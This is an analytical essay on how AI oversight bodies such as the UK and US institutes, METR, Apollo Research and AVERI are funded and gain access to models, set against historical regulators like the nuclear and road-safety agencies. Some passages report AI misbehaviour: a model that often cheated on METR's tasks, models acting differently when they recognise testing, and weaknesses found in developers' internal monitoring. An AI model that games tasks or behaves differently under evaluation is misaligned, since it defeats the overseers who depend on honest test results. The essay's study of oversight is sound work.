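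The terms were less stable than the arrangement. They moved towards Boeing when the FAA was about fifty years old and partly back again after the crashes, which is roughly what Bernstein would predict. (The FAA's former duty to promote aviation may have helped, but delegation is older than the FAA.)

### When borrowers began paying for their own ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They are private companies, so they resemble private AI evaluators more than the government institutes. John Moody published the first ratings of American railway bonds in 1909, in a manual sold to investors, and investors kept paying for ratings for about sixty years.

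Around 1970 Moody's and Fitch began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed for corporate bonds in 1974. The economist Lawrence White lists several possible reasons in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010). One is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share rating manuals without paying for them. Another is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970 had frightened lenders, which made borrowers more willing to pay for a reassuring rating.

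Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did, which lets researchers test whether it matters who pays. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more to gain from being generous, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. Something else might have changed at S&P in 1974, but it would also have to explain why the rise was concentrated in those bonds.

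The rating agencies' founding arrangement lasted for two generations, then disappeared within a few years once the business reasons for it had weakened. Its replacement, in which issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities, has been hard to change. The agencies gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and in 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would choose which agency rated certain new securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the issuer-pays arrangement is still in place.

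### How the institutes gained access to models

AI companies helped arrange their own oversight from the start, much as Stigler would expect. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. In June Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to models for safety research. In November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers and a group of governments agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and set no penalty for releasing a model without outside testing.

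The UK institute soon found the promise difficult to use. By early 2024, companies were asking how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a problem. In April, Politico reported that, of the largest developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-deployment evaluation. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June, about seven months after the summit.

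The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They covered access to major new models before and after release, joint research on risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. The institute planned to give this feedback jointly with its British counterpart. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the British institute before it was renamed the AI Security Institute, reports that the two institutes had signed a memorandum of understanding and started joint testing.

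The agreements survived the change of president, although the US institute renegotiated them to fit its new mission. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST has not published the full texts with its announcement, but it gives a fair amount of detail:

- The institute can test models before and after release, and do other research on them.
- Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model is capable of.
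- Experts from other parts of government may take part, through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.

By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no power to delay a release. It also doesn't explain who decides whether to publish a result, which became an important question a month later.

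Britain's agreements with AI companies combine testing with other government aims. The government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These include promises to cooperate with the UK institute, but they also cover using the companies' models in public services and attracting investment. A December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind focuses more on research and includes sharing the company's models and data with the institute. A minister who wants a company to build data centres in Britain has a reason to avoid offending it, whatever the testers find. That conflict would exist without the memorandums, but they let the companies raise testing and investment in the same meeting.

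### Why access stayed voluntary

Access to unreleased models has remained voluntary in Britain and the United States, even though the US institute has worked under two presidents and had three names, and each institute's mission has changed at least once. The simplest explanation is that neither country's legislature has made access compulsory. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but Parliament had not passed them by early December 2026. The US institute's current mandate from NIST refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators.

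In October 2023, President Biden used emergency industrial powers to order developers to report the results of their own safety tests. The order did not require them to hand over their models, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The testing agreements outlasted it. They imposed fewer obligations, so companies had less reason to fight them.

Other parts of the US government have also relied on voluntary arrangements, which suggests that voluntary access is not mainly a habit of the US institute. The tests of models' hacking abilities that the White House ordered in June 2026 are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach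 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. In Britain, several developers agreed to ten principles for responsible AI in early December, after a meeting with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts conferences, drafted the principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

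Governments and companies in general seem to prefer voluntary arrangements because both benefit from them. Companies get free testing from people with access to classified knowledge about weapons, and governments learn about new models without having to pass a law. Officials who worry about falling behind China in AI are also reluctant to impose a legal requirement that might delay American releases.

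A company that refuses a voluntary agreement may still face consequences, because governments have other ways to put pressure on it. CIO Dive quotes an analyst, Nick Patience, who saw the May 2026 agreements as "political insurance" for businesses that buy from Google, Microsoft and xAI. That protection has limits, since the Department of Defense formally designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026 even though Anthropic was already working with the institute.

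A tester without legal powers may also start to censor itself. Suppose being tested is worth 10 units to a developer, because the testers find faults and the company gains some goodwill, but a damaging report would do it 100 units of harm. The developer benefits from taking part only if the chance of a damaging report is below 10%. The testers can work this out without being threatened, and avoid the reports most likely to end the arrangement. If the law imposed a penalty of 50 units for refusing, the developer would be better off taking part even with a 55% chance of a damaging report. The pressure to self-censor recurs with each new model and doesn't depend on what the founders did in 2023.

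### Who pays the private evaluators

Private evaluators face the same problem without government backing. They also have to raise their own money, and the organisations with the most to spend on AI testing are the AI companies they test.

METR has so far avoided taking money from AI companies. It began with informal pilots, for which companies provided non-public access and free computing, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains. No formal arrangements committed companies to provide access at the time. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it takes no compensation for its evaluations, and its general rules bar funding from AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use (tokens or credits), which it uses for evaluations and its own research.

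METR's rules on individual donors seem to have become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated post that METR was open to donations from employees of frontier developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such money made up less than half of its funding. According to its current page about itself, METR cannot accept any donations from employees of frontier developers. This rule is probably the later one, because the page is current.

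METR competes with the developers for staff, and Barnes describes their "skyrocketing" pay as a constraint on hiring. That pressure would easily explain a loosening of METR's rule, but METR has kept it, so the rule is a better candidate for an imprint than voluntary access is. METR has not yet had to choose between the rule and its survival, though. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, equal to seven years of the US institute's usual budget. The UK institute is one of METR's funders, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical help.

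Apollo Research has changed much more. When it launched in 2023, it wrote that philanthropists or governments would ideally provide all its money. It thought it might one day sell audits or software, but was "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives". Philanthropists did support it, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records one grant of about $2.2 million.

In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It gave growing demand as the main reason (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised money from investors and was setting up a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI agents. It wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using agents, so it could end up selling software to a developer whose models it also evaluates.

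Its leaders tried to limit the risks by reserving some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its investors and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Philanthropy still pays for some of the research. Whether these measures are enough will depend on how the board handles a conflict between the two sides of the business, and no such conflict has become public so far.

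Apollo's 2023 post named a public benefit corporation as one of the options, so Apollo gave up a preference but did not break a founding promise. METR and Apollo were founded within about a year of each other, in the same field and with similar worries about incentives, but they now have quite different rules. The conditions they shared in 2023 can't explain the difference. Their founders' choices might explain it, since Apollo left itself room to become a company, although METR has also had more success with donors.

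Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier developers. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and does not plan to become a regular auditor itself. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it will run a few pilot audits and that no single donor provides most of its money. Five AI companies had offered it credits. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that it accepts credits from frontier developers but no cash.

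| | METR | Apollo Research | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main source of money** | Donations | Investors, with some philanthropy | Donations |
| **From developers** | Free credits and access, but no money | Access; possible sales of monitoring tools | Credits, but no cash |
| **From developers' employees** | Not allowed | No published rule | Allowed from non-executives |
| **Change since founding** | Apparently stricter on donors | Non-profit project to public benefit corporation | Too new to judge |

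Free credits are worth a lot to an organisation that runs thousands of tests, and a company can stop providing them. Depending on them is still less of a problem than depending on one customer for salaries. An evaluator that loses its credits could buy access to released models at the normal price and run fewer tests.

Philanthropy may not be able to fund a whole industry of evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to set up. This would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but the developers would still be paying, and they share an interest in mild reports. A fee set by law and spent by a public body would address this conflict of interest, but neither Britain nor the United States has passed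 the necessary legislation.

The White House has moved towards a model close to that of the rating agencies. The six companies in its accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline to finish. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the bond study gives some reason to expect generous results, especially from auditors who hope for more work. METR's current rules would not let it accept a fee for such an audit.

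### Who can block a report

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still need the company's approval to publish its findings. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement in 2026, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review did not lead METR to change its conclusions (METR 2026). But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same approval condition.

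METR also needed OpenAI's help to interpret the results. It was trying to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The model often cheated, so the estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't trust either number. It relied partly on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

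METR had already shown that better terms were possible. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. None of the four had the right to approve the final report, but each could redact or anonymise information about itself. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part.

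METR was open about how these relationships affected its work. It pushed back only on redactions it considered important, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Most editors would cut such claims too, but knowing that it will need the same companies again next year could influence METR's judgement of what is relevant.

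The approval condition for GPT-5.6 Sol came after the pilot in which companies had no veto over the public report. METR's independence therefore varies from one agreement to the next rather than steadily rising or falling with age, as we would expect if each deal depends on what the evaluator wants to see and what the company will accept.

There is some good evidence that an oversight body can criticise a company and keep its access. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that its models posed very little risk through automated research. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn. This counts against a strong version of the capture story, in which one bad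 review ends the relationship. But Anthropic had asked for the review, and companies that invite criticism probably tolerate it better than those that don't. Outsiders also can't see which evaluations companies have quietly declined. METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

Developers regard outside testing as something to use when it helps. In a report on its members' practices, Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a supplement to the companies' own, "where appropriate". Under voluntary agreements, the companies decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

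### When testers don't need permission

Evaluators can test open-weight models without asking the developer, so these models make it possible to tell whether an evaluator works with developers out of habit or because it needs their help. If METR worked with developers mainly out of habit, it would presumably seek their cooperation on open-weight models too.

METR lists 15 model evaluation reports up to September 2026. It produced twelve in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, with no company involvement. The US and UK institutes have also tested Chinese open-weight models. This suggests that testers ask for permission because they need it. The comparison is imperfect, because an American or British tester might not want or be able to get a partnership with a Chinese company anyway.

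The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also says that developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access, as Kahn explains. The EU AI Office therefore started in a stronger position than the institutes in London and Washington. If it regularly gets material that developers refuse to give those institutes, the law will be the most likely reason. If it gets much the same material, the companies' control of the technical information may matter more than the legal right to ask for it.

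That second result is quite possible, because testers increasingly want things that a developer can't hand over in a single file. Models often recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. One of the main ways to detect this is to read the model's written reasoning, but Apollo Research (2026) notes that evaluators have access to it only under the "current voluntary access paradigm". Some failures also happen long before a model is finished. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of final versions could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose earlier in development.

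Apollo proposes placing "embedded" evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees, and publishing their assessments. METR has tried a limited version of this. One of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and a METR employee and a researcher from another non-profit later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An embedded evaluator would see far more than METR could in 2023, but would work among the developer's staff every day, much like the engineers who certified aircraft for the FAA from inside Boeing. The obvious safeguard is for someone other than the developer to choose, pay and dismiss the evaluator.

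## What makes an oversight body break with its founding pattern?

Several founding choices of the AI bodies have lasted mainly because nobody has tried very hard to change them. Older agencies went through accidents, new laws, lost court cases and changes of government. Some worked quite differently afterwards, though they usually kept part of the founding pattern.

### New layers on old ones

The later sensitive periods that Marquis and Tilcsik describe usually come with a major transition, such as a crisis, when old routines are in doubt and people look outside for new ones. The new imprint is normally layered over the old one rather than replacing it.

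De Cuyper and colleagues saw this happen in a social venture, a business with a social purpose, whose founders left soon after starting it. *Doing Good while Making Profit* (De Cuyper, 2016), an early version of the study, describes a venture with little hierarchy and few formal procedures, where at first every member had a vote. Its social aims attracted people who already cared about them, and those people kept the aims alive after the founders left. New leaders and outside events then added other features. The original imprint lasted but came to serve a different function. Similarly, the bakery might still open at five but use the early hours to bake for supermarkets.

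De Cuyper studied a single venture and chose it as an extreme case because managers had so little influence there. Ministers have far more influence over a government institute. A change after a crisis shows a new sensitive period only if the new feature outlasts the crisis.

### The nuclear regulator that kept its old outlook

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: to keep making nuclear weapons, encourage private nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the third job, describes the three in a history as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". According to the NRC, the AEC put weapons and promotion first, and the public gradually lost trust in its safety work.

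The AEC had started to change before Congress broke it up. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency was not properly considering the environmental effects of new plants. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal. That autumn he told industry executives that the AEC should act as a referee and that solving their problems was not its job.

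Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Its regulatory staff moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and a separate energy agency took over the promotion of nuclear power. This removed the legal cause of the AEC's outlook, so the case is close to an ideal test of whether a founding outlook persists after the conditions that produced it have gone.

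On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to find out why. Six months later, its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that preventing another accident as serious would require fundamental changes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's organisation, practices and, "above all", attitudes.

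The report's chapter on the agency, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describes signs of the "old promotional philosophy" among key officials below the commissioners. The investigators pointed to several practices:

- The NRC was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had a licence. Before the accident, it had not systematically considered whether older plants needed improvement.
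- Staff could label a problem "generic", meaning that it affected many plants, and then license a plant without solving it. The damaged reactor had been running with several safety issues unresolved, 13 months after it received its licence.
- Inspectors often made no independent checks and relied heavily on the companies' own records. The agency made little use of even its limited power to issue fines.

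Some of the NRC's other faults look less like promotion of the industry. Applicants had to show that a plant could cope with one failure, but not with two independent failures at once, which is what happened at Three Mile Island. The NRC also paid close attention to equipment and very little to the people operating it, as did its own accident investigators. A staff of reactor engineers could easily think this way without wanting to help the industry, so the focus on equipment may come from the agency's original expertise rather than its original mission.

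Joseph Hendrie's career shows how the promotional outlook could survive the split. He was the NRC's chairman at the time of the accident and had earlier been a senior licensing official at the AEC. In 1972 a colleague there suggested banning a type of reactor containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Hendrie found the idea attractive but warned that a ban could well be the end of nuclear power.

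The evidence for an imprint is good but not conclusive. The old outlook lasted at least four years after the duty to promote nuclear power ended, but that is not very long, and many of the same people were still there. The oil crisis had also made politicians keen on nuclear power, so the pressure to license plants never really stopped.

### What Three Mile Island changed

*Three Mile Island* (2004), by the NRC's historian J. Samuel Walker, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation. A commissioner wrote to a House subcommittee chairman in December 1979 that the NRC agreed with most of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations (NRC, 1979). For more than a year after the accident, the agency issued no new full-power licences. It tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and stationed more inspectors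 permanently at plants. It also set up an office to look for warning patterns in plants' operating records, which nobody had done systematically before.

The agency's leadership changed less. The investigators had wanted a single administrator from outside to replace the five commissioners and bring in "new blood". Carter kept the five-member commission but gave the chairman more authority, especially in emergencies. He also replaced Hendrie as chairman, but Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner and briefly returned as chairman in 1981. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review of the agency's first five years by Congress's auditors at GAO, called for "more aggressive leadership".

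In a report quoted in Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the NRC warned that some people in the industry still thought an accident was impossible, and that the effect of Three Mile Island would fade.

It did fade in one respect. In 1985 the NRC made it harder for its staff to impose new requirements on existing plants. Unless a change was needed for adequate protection of the public, staff had to show that it would make the plant substantially safer and that the gain justified the cost. This looks rather like the reluctance investigators had criticised in 1979. But the agency had ordered many changes in a hurry after the accident, and the industry had some reason to complain that not all were worthwhile. An appeals court struck down the rule in 1987 because its wording could have let costs limit even basic protection, and the NRC issued a corrected version the next year.

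### Promotion returns to nuclear regulation

Half a century after the split, Congress moved the NRC's mission part of the way back. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear power. The statement the commission approved in January 2025 includes "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

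President Trump went further in May 2025. He ordered the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also gave it until November 2026 to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations. In June 2025 he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

The pressure for this came from outside the agency, as it had in 1954, rather than from a return of the AEC's founding influence. Congress and two presidents wanted more nuclear power for reasons of their own time, including climate change and growing demand for electricity.

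Trump's order criticised the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks, which is implicitly a claim about imprinting. If that is right, the caution that followed Three Mile Island was a second imprint that lasted more than forty years. But the small number of new reactors in that period is poor evidence of such an imprint, because power companies had been cancelling plants throughout the NRC's first five years, as GAO noted, and high building costs continued to deter them.

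### The road-safety agency and the courts

The US road-safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, kept its mission but changed its methods. Congress founded it in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused car makers of neglecting safety. The founders wanted to stop blaming drivers for every crash and make companies build cars that protected the people inside. They relied mainly on safety standards, rules that apply to all new cars. The agency's first head, the physician William Haddon, hoped that strict standards would force companies to develop better technology.

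In their 1990 book *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had largely turned away from setting safety standards for new cars by the mid-1970s. It concentrated instead on recalls, which require a manufacturer to deal with a defect in cars it has already sold. Mashaw and Harfst attribute much of this shift to the courts.

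Car makers could challenge a standard before it took effect, and judges examined the agency's evidence closely. In 1972 an appeals court agreed that the agency could require airbags or other automatic protection, but sent the rule back because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court threw out important parts of a braking standard for heavy vehicles. The agency did much better in court with recalls. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, judges held that it could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without finding the engineering fault behind them.

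This could change an agency's priorities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs five years to write a standard that has a 50% chance of surviving in court, and one year for a recall that has a 90% chance. In ten years, the team can expect either one successful standard or nine successful recalls. The standard might still save more lives, because most crashes don't start with a defective part. But the team would have nothing to show Congress for years, and might then lose in court.

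The courts were one cause among several. Ford's executives complained about the airbag rule to President Nixon in 1971, and the government delayed it later that year. In 1974 Congress made manufacturers repair safety defects free of charge, which made recalls much more useful. The same law banned the agency from requiring a very unpopular device that stopped a car from starting until the front seat belts were fastened. By then, the agency had already issued many of the easier standards. Mashaw and Harfst see the court rulings as part of a broader legal culture, in which it is easier to hold a company responsible for a faulty product than to require design changes to every car.

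Courts can also stop a new government from abandoning an agency's earlier work. President Reagan's officials cancelled the automatic-protection rule in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that they had not given adequate reasons, and the agency issued a new version in 1984.

### How Brazilian regulators grew

A body that starts out weak can also gain money and powers later. *Building Regulatory Bodies in the Brazilian States* (Cohon, 2013) studies agencies that state governments created in the 1990s as they privatised power companies and other public services. The agencies had very similar legal designs, but by 2010 some were strong while others barely functioned.

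Two of them, Agergs and Arce, opened in 1997. Agergs, in the fairly rich southern state of Rio Grande do Sul, concentrated on highways and transport. Arce, in the poor north-eastern state of Ceará, concentrated on electricity and sanitation. By 2010 Arce's well-qualified staff earned the maximum for public employees, while Agergs had not adjusted its salaries since the late 1990s and kept losing people. Agergs also still depended on the state prosecutor to punish companies that broke the rules.

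In Cohon's explanation, a mayor can claim the credit when the town's water or electricity improves, but a better highway between towns is less useful to any one mayor. Brazilian governors rely on mayors to deliver votes in state elections, so they listen when mayors praise an agency. The agency's directors can use that praise to ask for more staff and wider powers.

Differences between agencies also seem to have affected the public. In Mato Grosso, which had one of the stronger agencies, power cuts fell from an average of 39.8 a year in 2000 to 21.9 in 2010. In Bahia they rose slightly, from 10.7 to 11.2. Bahia's agency had no permanent staff and had lost its role in electricity because the federal regulator thought it wasn't independent enough. The comparison slightly overstates Mato Grosso's success, since it started with far more power cuts and so had more room to improve.

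Cohon's study is evidence that a body's initial budget and legal powers don't determine its future. But it also gives great weight to another early choice, the subjects an agency works on first. Each success makes the next request for money easier, which is path dependence rather than imprinting.

An AI institute needs politicians who can see what they get from its work. A report on a model's hacking skills gives a security minister something to act on. Research on how AI affects democracy may be just as important but win the institute few allies when ministers set its budget.

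### Does adapting help an agency to survive?

Scholars of public administration mostly assume that agencies must adapt to survive. Organisational ecologists, who study how whole populations of organisations grow and shrink, think change is often more dangerous than staying the same. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) tested both views on 142 independent American federal agencies between 1933 and 2011. It compared each agency's stated purposes from one year to the next and found that 42 agencies never changed them and 13 changed them at least 20 times.

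Changing the mission made no clear difference to survival overall, but the timing seemed to matter a lot. An agency that changed its mission in the year before a new law about it faced roughly seven times the usual risk of closure, while one that did so two years after the law faced about an eighth of the usual risk. The researchers suggest that agencies do best to wait for a clear order from politicians and then follow it.

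That advice rests on very few cases. Judging from the averages Boin and colleagues published, only about 50 of their 4,885 yearly observations involved a change in the year before a law, and about five of those ended in closure. The causation could also run the other way. Officials who see a hostile law coming might rewrite the mission in a last, unsuccessful attempt to save their agency.

The study covers only independent agencies, so it would have left out an institute inside a department. In 2025, politicians imposed new missions on the British and American institutes, so in that respect they are more like agencies that followed orders, although the orders came from a minister and a commerce secretary rather than from a legislature. In the study, agencies in the smallest quarter by budget had about three times the risk of closure of the rest, which is less reassuring for the US institute.

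### Comparing the four triggers

| Trigger | Main example | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Training, emergency planning, inspections and the use of operating data | The five commissioners and much of the staff |
| **New statute** | The end of the AEC, 1974 | The legal mission and the organisation around it | The regulatory staff and some of their outlook |
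| **Court ruling** | The car-safety cases of the 1970s | Which powers the agency preferred to use | The mission and the powers themselves |
| **Change of government** | The NRC from 2025 | Priorities, deadlines and a commissioner | The statutes behind the agency |

The triggers are harder to separate than they appear in the table. The Three Mile Island accident led to change partly through President Carter's decisions, and the road-safety agency turned to recalls under pressure from both judges and Congress.

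A disaster seems to change daily practice fastest, but it may add few new ideas. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* found that people inside and outside the agency had repeatedly criticised it in depth before the 1979 accident, with very little result. The accident gave those criticisms force. An agency that nobody had studied beforehand might have learned much less from the same event.

A statute can change an agency's powers but does little to change how its staff think. Among the older agencies in this comparison, the Federal Trade Commission probably made the deepest break, around 1970, when a new chairman reportedly removed more than half of the senior staff. At the NRC, by contrast, the law changed the mission first and most of the staff stayed.

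Changes of government work quickly, but the next government can often reverse them. A future president could cancel Trump's 2025 order to the NRC in a day, while removing the mission language of the 2024 act would take another act of Congress. Court rulings are slower and narrower, but their effect builds up as officials learn which kinds of decision courts uphold.

### Which triggers have the AI bodies met?

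Of the four triggers, only a change of government has clearly altered the British and American institutes. New ministers renamed both institutes and narrowed their missions, most sharply in the United States. Neither has gained its own statute, although a bill in Congress would give the US institute one.

The EU AI Office has had more legal backing. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, about half a year after the Commission created the office. The act's original timetable set August 2026 as the start of the power to fine makers of general-purpose models. The act completed the office's founding more than it broke with it, because the Commission had set up the office with the act in mind.

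No known court ruling has redirected any of the AI bodies. The British and American institutes don't issue binding orders, so developers have little to challenge. The EU office is more exposed because a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. If judges demand very detailed proof that a model is dangerous but readily uphold fines for missing documents, officials may come to prefer cases about documents, much as the American road-safety agency came to prefer recalls.

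There has also been no AI accident that changed an oversight body as Three Mile Island changed the NRC. The closest case is the UK institute's own incident with AI agents in 2026. The institute sensibly tightened its security afterwards, but the incident was small and did not lead it to break with its founding pattern.

In the United States, fear of a disaster has so far had more effect than any actual disaster. Worry about what new models could do in cyberattacks led to the June 2026 order that gave classified testing to security agencies, and it was also part of the background to that month's halt in publication. The American institute lost some control over its work without a public investigation like the one that identified what the nuclear regulator needed to fix after Three Mile Island.

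## Do later bodies copy the first ones?

By the end of 2025, at least half a dozen more governments had announced an AI institute, and most used the name that Britain and the United States had chosen in 2023. Members of the US Congress have since drafted three bills that would create a much stronger body. If later bodies copy the first two institutes, some of the choices officials made hurriedly in November 2023 could outlast those institutes.

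Bodies can resemble each other without copying, so the most useful features to compare are those that neither body's circumstances required. Stinchcombe expected organisations founded in the same period to look alike because their founders have the same materials to work with. Two bakeries that open in the same year may both buy gas ovens because that is what the suppliers sell. If both also paint their doors the same odd shade of green, one probably copied the other.

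### Why a new body would copy an old one

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the standard account of why organisations come to resemble each other. When nobody knows what works, copying a respected organisation is easier than experimenting. Organisations also face pressure to conform from the governments and partners they depend on, and they look more legitimate if they take the expected form. Finally, people with the same training move between organisations and bring the same ideas of good practice.

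All of this applied to AI in 2024. No one could yet show that an institute made AI safer, but a Canadian official who had to propose something could point to the UK's institute. At a summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU agreed that their institutes and similar bodies should work together, so a government without one risked being left out of that work. Canada opened its institute eight days before the first meeting of their network, and South Korea opened one six days after the meeting ended. Both governments had announced their plans months earlier, so the meeting probably affected the timing more than the decision to open them.

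Staff could also carry habits across borders. Britain's AI safety agreements with the United States and Canada, both from spring 2024, allowed for staff exchanges.

Later bodies can copy the structure of earlier ones without copying how they work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt the visible structure outsiders expect, while their daily work continues much as it would have otherwise. Founders also have more than one model to copy. *The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández-i-Marín, 2011) traced the creation of agencies in 48 countries and 16 industries since the 1920s. A government setting up an electricity regulator could borrow from electricity regulators abroad or from its own telecoms regulator, and the importance of each source changed as the general model spread. A new AI institute could likewise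 take its name from the UK's institute and nearly everything else from a ministry in its own government.

### The institutes that came later

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers, and their work centred on evaluations. The paper presents this as a simplified snapshot, and part of it was soon out of date, since two of the three had dropped "safety" from their names by the following summer.

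| | Date | Host | Legal powers | Main work | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | None | Guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems | Voluntary; a memorandum with Anthropic from October 2025 |
| **Singapore** | May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | None | Research on testing, including tests in several languages | Voluntary |
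| **Canada** | November 2024 | The federal industry department | None | Research, much of it through existing research bodies | Voluntary |
| **South Korea** | November 2024 | ETRI, a state electronics laboratory | None of its own, but a law provides for the institute | Testing and policy research | Voluntary; makers of the largest models have safety duties to the science ministry |
| **India** | Announced January 2025 | The electronics ministry's IndiaAI programme | None | Projects at universities, for example on bias and deepfakes | Voluntary |
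| **Australia** | Announced November 2025 | The federal industry department | None | Testing models and advising regulators | Voluntary |

All of these bodies started without legal powers, as the UK institute did, but this is weak evidence that they copied it. A minister can usually set up a research unit without asking the legislature, while a regulator needs a law. The companies that build the strongest models are also mostly based outside these six countries, which makes compulsory access harder to enforce. Officials might therefore have made the same choice without the UK's example.

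The name is better evidence of copying. Much of the Canadian programme pays other people to do research, and "AI safety institute" is not an obvious name for an office that does that. Singapore gave the name to a centre for digital trust that had already been running for two years. Both countries seem to have copied the name more than the organisation behind it, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

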